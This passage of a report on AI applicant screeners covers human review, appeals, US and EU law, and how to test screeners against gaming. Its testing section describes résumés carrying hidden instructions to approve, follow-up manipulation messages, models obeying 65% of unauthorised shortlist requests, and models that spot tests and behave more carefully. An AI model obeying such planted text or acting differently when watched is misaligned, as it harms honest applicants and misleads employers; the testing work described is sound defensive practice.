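**A person** should decide whether to reject an applicant for fraud. If a detector flags 92 of 1,000 documents and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 23 hours, a small burden compared with wrongly accusing dozens of people. But HMRC had people handling its cases throughout, so having a person involved isn't enough. The reviewer needs to see the original evidence and the applicant's reply, and must be free to overrule the software.

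The organisation should tell applicants which claim is in doubt and what would settle it. This information also helps a forger who wants to try again, so the organisation can leave out how it spotted the problem. For example, "The dates on your payslip and reference differ" gives an honest applicant enough information to respond.

**Appeals** catch many errors. KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get?* reports that workers in California who appealed a denial of unemployment benefits won more than half the time. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials nationally over ten years were improper. NELP campaigns for workers, but the figures come from the US Department of Labor. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would help explain why the California figure is much higher.

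An appeal also takes time, and an unemployed person still has to pay rent while waiting. In hiring, somebody else may have the job by the time the appeal is decided. An organisation should therefore hear from the applicant before it decides, and offer a place in the next round if it discovers a mistake too late. Appeals don't help people who never apply, and in Deshpande and Li's study, those who would have won only on appeal were the most likely not to apply.

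### US law on background reports

The main US protection is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers reports that an employer obtains from an outside background-checking company. Before requesting a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone even partly because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights. After the rejection, it must tell them which company supplied the report and that they can dispute errors. The company usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. The Act doesn't make the employer hold the job open, and it generally doesn't apply when the employer's own staff phone a university.

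A lawsuit now tests whether an AI screening tool can count as such a company. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores people from 0 to 5 for employers. Their complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that Eightfold collects "sensitive and often inaccurate information" about applicants without their knowledge. They also say applicants had no chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that the suit doesn't allege that the algorithm is biased.

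The case moved from a California court to a federal one, where Eightfold moved in April to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the Act doesn't cover its software, which employers use internally to analyse information from applicants. Much may depend on where the information comes from. A tool that scores only the submitted résumé resembles the employer's own spreadsheet, while one that adds data from social media, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold's does, is more like a background-checking service.

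Applicants can also turn to discrimination law. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed California discrimination claims over Workday's screening tools to proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, 2026). States are adding their own rules. Colorado replaced its original AI law with one that has narrower notice and disclosure duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

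### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

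Having a person sign off on decisions doesn't necessarily avoid these limits. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that almost always rejects applicants with low screener scores.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI for recruitment, university admissions, public benefits, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The high-risk list omits home insurance claims, and its entry on credit excludes fraud detection, so it doesn't cover some systems that can wrongly accuse people.

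Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and resistant to manipulation. Organisations that use such a system must tell applicants that they are using it and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act also lets a person ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start in August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include most applicant screeners, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until the requirements apply, an applicant in the EU who wants a human to reconsider an automated rejection has to rely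 mainly on the GDPR.

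## Testing a screener against gaming

Before an organisation relies on a screener, it should run the screener on invented applications and compare the results with decisions that people have agreed in advance. The test has six steps:

1. Write cases with a clear correct decision.
2. Make paired versions of each case that differ in one manipulation.
3. Include plenty of eligible applicants.
4. Run every version several times.
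5. Send some manipulations as follow-up messages.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the passing score changes.

The test should cover the whole system, because an ordinary program that controls the verified record may stop a mistake that the model makes.

### Writing the cases

Each case needs an application for the screener to read and a private answer sheet. The answer sheet lists which claims are true and what each check would return. These are five versions of one case, for a job that requires a degree:

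| Version | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| The university has confirmed the degree | Approve |
| Nobody has confirmed the degree | Request evidence |
| Nobody has confirmed it, and the applicant writes that a certificate is attached when there is no file | Request evidence |
| Nobody has confirmed it, and the résumé contains a hidden instruction to approve | Request evidence |
| The university has confirmed it, and the résumé has a new layout | Approve |

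An added message also makes an application longer, so the version without the manipulation should include a harmless message of similar length. A program can check that rewriting hasn't changed the facts. Chen and Xiao used one that rejected 5 of 510 résumés because they had lost a required fact or gained a skill.

Careless pairing can produce a false effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether applicants' names affected five models' decisions. In one side experiment, names associated with Black applicants seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Nearly all of that gap disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications.

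Models can also recognise an obvious test and may behave more carefully when they do, so test cases should be as varied as real applications. When four applications differed only in the names, models that were asked about the purpose of the task called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applicants' qualifications also varied.

### Measuring both kinds of error

| Measure | How to calculate it |
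|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | Approvals of ineligible cases ÷ all decisions on ineligible cases |
| Lost approvals | Failures to approve eligible cases ÷ all decisions on eligible cases |
| Rank change | Places an applicant moves, or the share of the shortlist that changes, when only the manipulation differs |
| Disagreement between calls | Share of calls that differ from the most frequent answer to the same case |
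| Cost per correct decision | Total cost of models, staff and checks ÷ number of correct decisions |

A screener that rejects everyone looks perfectly robust if testers count only wrong approvals. On a test with 300 ineligible and 300 eligible cases, it gets 300 decisions right, while a screener that wrongly approves 2% of the ineligible cases and wrongly rejects 5% of the eligible ones gets 579 right. Testers should count requests for evidence separately, because a screener could also avoid wrong approvals by asking everyone for more documents.

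*Can AI Judge You?*, the November 2026 audit of LLM hiring tools, tested a case in which administrators, but not ordinary recruiters, may waive a job requirement. With no permission rules, models obeyed 65% of unauthorised requests to shortlist someone. Banning all such changes cut this to 6%, but a ban also blocks waivers the organisation wants. When the researchers told the models who had permission and marked the text of each request, unauthorised requests rarely worked, and three of the four models followed every authorised one.

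Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of applicant pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, so if no scores are tied, a τ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten has swapped. In Chen and Xiao's tests, changes in presentation alone gave an average τ of 0.755 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.630 for Mistral-7B. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, scored 0.992 but gave the stronger applicant the higher score only 49% of the time, so a high τ does not show that a ranking is accurate.

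Cost per correct decision can also mislead. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, which gives the expected cost of trying until an answer is correct. A screener can't keep trying, because nobody knows which of its decisions are correct, but the ratio still gives its average cost per correct decision. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, compared two LLMs with JEV, a cheaper model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. On 1,759 pairs of résumés and job adverts, GPT-6 Luna was right about 61% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol and JEV about 59%. At the listed prices, 1,000 correct decisions cost about $1.20 with Luna, $15.80 with Sol and $0.24 with JEV. But a coin toss would beat all three on this measure, because it is free and would be right about half the time. An employer should therefore rule out screeners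 that make too many errors before comparing costs.

### Choosing between applicants when one is clearly better

Researchers often judge hiring models by how well they agree with human recruiters, who also make mistakes. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building pairs in which one applicant is better by design. They started with 186 job adverts and had LLMs write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of these qualifications to make a weaker applicant, and added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. The better applicant in each pair therefore has all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

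The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed only in signs of race and gender. Models could choose either applicant or decline to choose, and declining was correct because the applicants were equally qualified. The table shows results for five of the nine models. The ranges reflect differences between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Declined to choose between equals, software jobs |
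|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 looks excellent on equal pairs because it often declines to choose, but it also declines when one applicant is better. Gemma has the opposite problem of choosing too often. For the median model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose, which a human reviewer could correct.

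The models chose correctly 9 percentage points less often, on average, on real résumés from Reddit that the researchers had edited in the same way. Real applicants are even harder to compare, because one may have more experience while the other has a better degree.

Castleman and colleagues found that when an award or membership revealed race and gender, models wrongly preferred White men to an equally qualified applicant 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other three groups. With names alone, the rates were 10% for White men and 11–12% for the other groups. When models had to choose, White men again had the lowest selection rates, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran found that names had no statistically reliable effect in newer models. Because results vary between models and methods, an employer should test its own system for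 fairness.

### Noticing when a required qualification is missing

*Can AI Judge You?* applied Castleman and colleagues' approach to 14 jobs in India. The study used 15 versions of a résumé for each job, 210 in all. One version had exactly the required qualifications, seven lacked one to three of them, and seven added one to three preferred qualifications. Four open-weight models each judged every résumé 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

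The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model responded to missing required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlisted less often, one missing | Shortlisted less often, three missing | Gave a lower average score, three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The shortlisting figures overstate how responsive the models are, because even a drop from 20 approvals in 20 calls to 19 counts as a response. For a backend software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time.

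A checklist only partly solves this. When the researchers asked models to mark each qualification as present or absent, all four reliably noticed extra qualifications, but their detection rates for missing required ones ranged from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). Requiring an exact quotation for each qualification, as in a claim table, should help. Some of the misses may be reasonable judgements, since human experts agreed with the intended ordering in only about 80% of 186 comparisons.

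The audit also found that all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it was listed second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it was listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for applicants listed first, so a tester can't correct for order with one general rule and should run every comparison in both orders.

A model's stated reasons may help expose a manipulated decision. In 2,191 comparisons, attempts to influence the screener reversed 93 decisions. New errors or contradictions appeared in the justifications for all 93, compared with only 8 of the 2,098 unchanged decisions.

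Both studies test whether models can read the qualifications an applicant claims, so a screener with a perfect score would still promote an applicant who adds a skill they lack. An employer needs these tests to establish basic competence and the manipulated cases to test resistance to gaming.

### Separating a manipulation from ordinary variation

A model can give different answers to the same application. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 CVs seven times with each model. In a typical run, 30% of the applicants in Luna's average top five for a job dropped out of the top five, as did 18% of those in Sol's. This was partly because many scores were tied. The figure for JEV was 3%. Laya, an open model, gave identical answers every time, but its decisions were hardly better than chance.

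Adding a name or demographic label changed the LLMs' shortlists about as much as rerunning the LLMs without any changes. A tester who runs each version only once could easily mistake this run-to-run variation for the effect of a manipulation.

Counting changes in both directions helps distinguish a manipulation's effect from random variation. Suppose a manipulation turns 12 of 200 rejections into approvals, while 2 other cases change from approval to rejection. Random variation alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the manipulation probably works.

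A screener can make different decisions about the same applicants when run twice, even if it passes a similar number each time. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two GPT-5.4 runs with the same setup on 1,131 research papers. The runs kept similar numbers of papers but disagreed on 94 of them, or 8.3%. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one call to a small, older model gave the same result as the majority of 20 calls for 92.5% of prompts, and three calls raised this to 95%. Three calls per application are a reasonable minimum, with more for applications near the cutoff.

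For ineligible cases, testers should report the share of calls that end in approval, not just the majority decision. If a screener approves an ineligible applicant in 5% of calls, that applicant has about a 40% chance of getting through in ten tries.

### How many cases are enough

If a screener approves none of 130 independent ineligible cases, the test rules out wrong-approval rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but any lower rate remains possible. At a true rate of 2.3%, the chance of seeing no wrong approvals is (1 − 0.023)¹³⁰, or about 5%. A funder that receives 8,000 ineligible applications would wrongly approve about 180 of them at that rate.

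To rule out a rate of *p* or more, the number of cases without a wrong approval has to be at least

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*),

which is roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no wrong approvals |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out a wrong-approval rate of 0.5% takes 598 cases if the screener makes no wrong approvals, and 947 if it makes one. With only 130 cases, a screener whose true rate is 0.5% would make no wrong approvals about half the time.

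The formula assumes that cases are independent. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol on 130 ineligible requests and saw no approvals, but the requests came from only 10 policies. If all requests under one policy succeeded or failed together, there would be only 10 independent cases, and the true approval rate could be as high as 26%. The right upper limit is probably between 2.3% and 26%. Running one case 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent cases either, so a tester should spread cases over many jobs, policies and types of claim.

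Eligible cases need the same care. Yao and colleagues used 15, and a screener that approves all 15 could still wrongly reject up to 18% of eligible cases.

One attempt by a skilled attacker can provide more evidence than hundreds of routine cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds against a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. A single failed attack is therefore nine times as likely if the system is strong. If routine prompts cause harm 0.1% of the time in the weak system and 0.05% in the strong one, it would take about 4,400 harmless results to provide as much evidence. These rates are illustrative, but testers can estimate their own by trying an attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the screener.

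### Follow-up messages and model changes

Testing only single applications will miss screeners that trust a false claim more when it arrives later. Testers can easily copy Yao and colleagues' paired design, which puts the same words inside the request in one version and in a separate message in the other. They should send the separate message after a rejection, after a neutral acknowledgement and after a promise to consider more information. The test should also include some eligible applicants who follow up with evidence that a check then confirms, to see whether the screener accepts it.

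Long conversations may matter less. Yao and colleagues followed up on requests that three of the more resistant model settings had denied twice. Their third and fourth messages produced 1 approval in 782 calls. An applicant who changed tactics after each reply might do better.

When the organisation changes models, it should rerun the whole test and has to reset the passing score. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the passing score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so a score set for one model could be badly wrong for the other.

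*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it and retesting after even minor updates. Fixing the version may not be enough, because the model may change while its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of the eight runs in June, although both used the same named version of GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the difference to an unannounced update. This is a single case, but it is a good reason to run a small set of tests every week.

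*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. It measures change between versions as the share of requests in the permanent set whose outcome differs. Testers need to compare this share with how often two runs of the same version disagree. If two runs of the old version disagree on 8% of cases, a 9% difference between old and new suggests little change, while 20% suggests a lot. Testers should also look at results for individual categories. After model changes, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found failures on particular tasks that overall accuracy would have hidden.

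### What laboratory tests miss

A fixed set of test cases doesn't capture how applicants adapt. If a trick works on 1% of attempts and 50 people each try it once, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds and can tell the others how. Testers should therefore let some attackers see the screener's replies and revise their applications, and should add new tricks to the test as they appear.

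Records of past fraud are a poor source of correct answers because they contain only the fraud that somebody found. A screener that matches those records perfectly may still miss all the fraud that went undetected.

Outcomes are also missing for everyone the organisation turned down. An employer that hires 20 of 1,000 applicants can't see how the other 980 would have performed. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It makes false rejections almost impossible to detect, and it can make a useful score look useless. If every hire scored above 90, for example, the employer can learn little from their later performance about whether applicants who score in the 90s do better than those who score in the 60s.

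### Checking the live system

**Random deep checks** of accepted applicants can find fraud that the screener missed and discourage some applicants from attempting it. They need evidence that the normal process didn't use, such as a call to the issuer when the screener relied on an uploaded certificate. Suppose a funder randomly checks 60 of 600 approved applications and finds 3 with false claims. The estimated share of approved applications with false claims is 5%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 14%. If trials on known false claims show that the deep check catches only 80%, the estimate rises to 6.25%.

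A small employer will learn less, because even if it checks all 20 new hires and finds nothing, the long-run rate could still be nearly 14%. It should therefore combine results from several rounds of hiring. It should also recheck some randomly chosen rejected applicants, because checks on successful ones can't reveal false rejections.

**Seeded test applications** are invented applications that an organisation sends through its own live system. Researchers have long used fictitious applications to study discrimination by employers. Because the organisation knows which claims are false, it can measure how many its full process catches. It should include eligible invented applicants too, make the applications realistic, and remove them before they take an interview or a place from a real person. To test ranking, it can add them to a copy of the applicant pool.

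**Later performance** shows whether the screener's scores predict anything useful. To learn about applicants below the cutoff, the organisation can offer an interview or a small grant to a few chosen at random from those who narrowly missed it. This is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but not when hiring surgeons. Managers who rate new employees shouldn't see the screener's scores, which could influence their ratings. Good performance doesn't prove that an application was honest, since someone with an invented degree may still do the job well.
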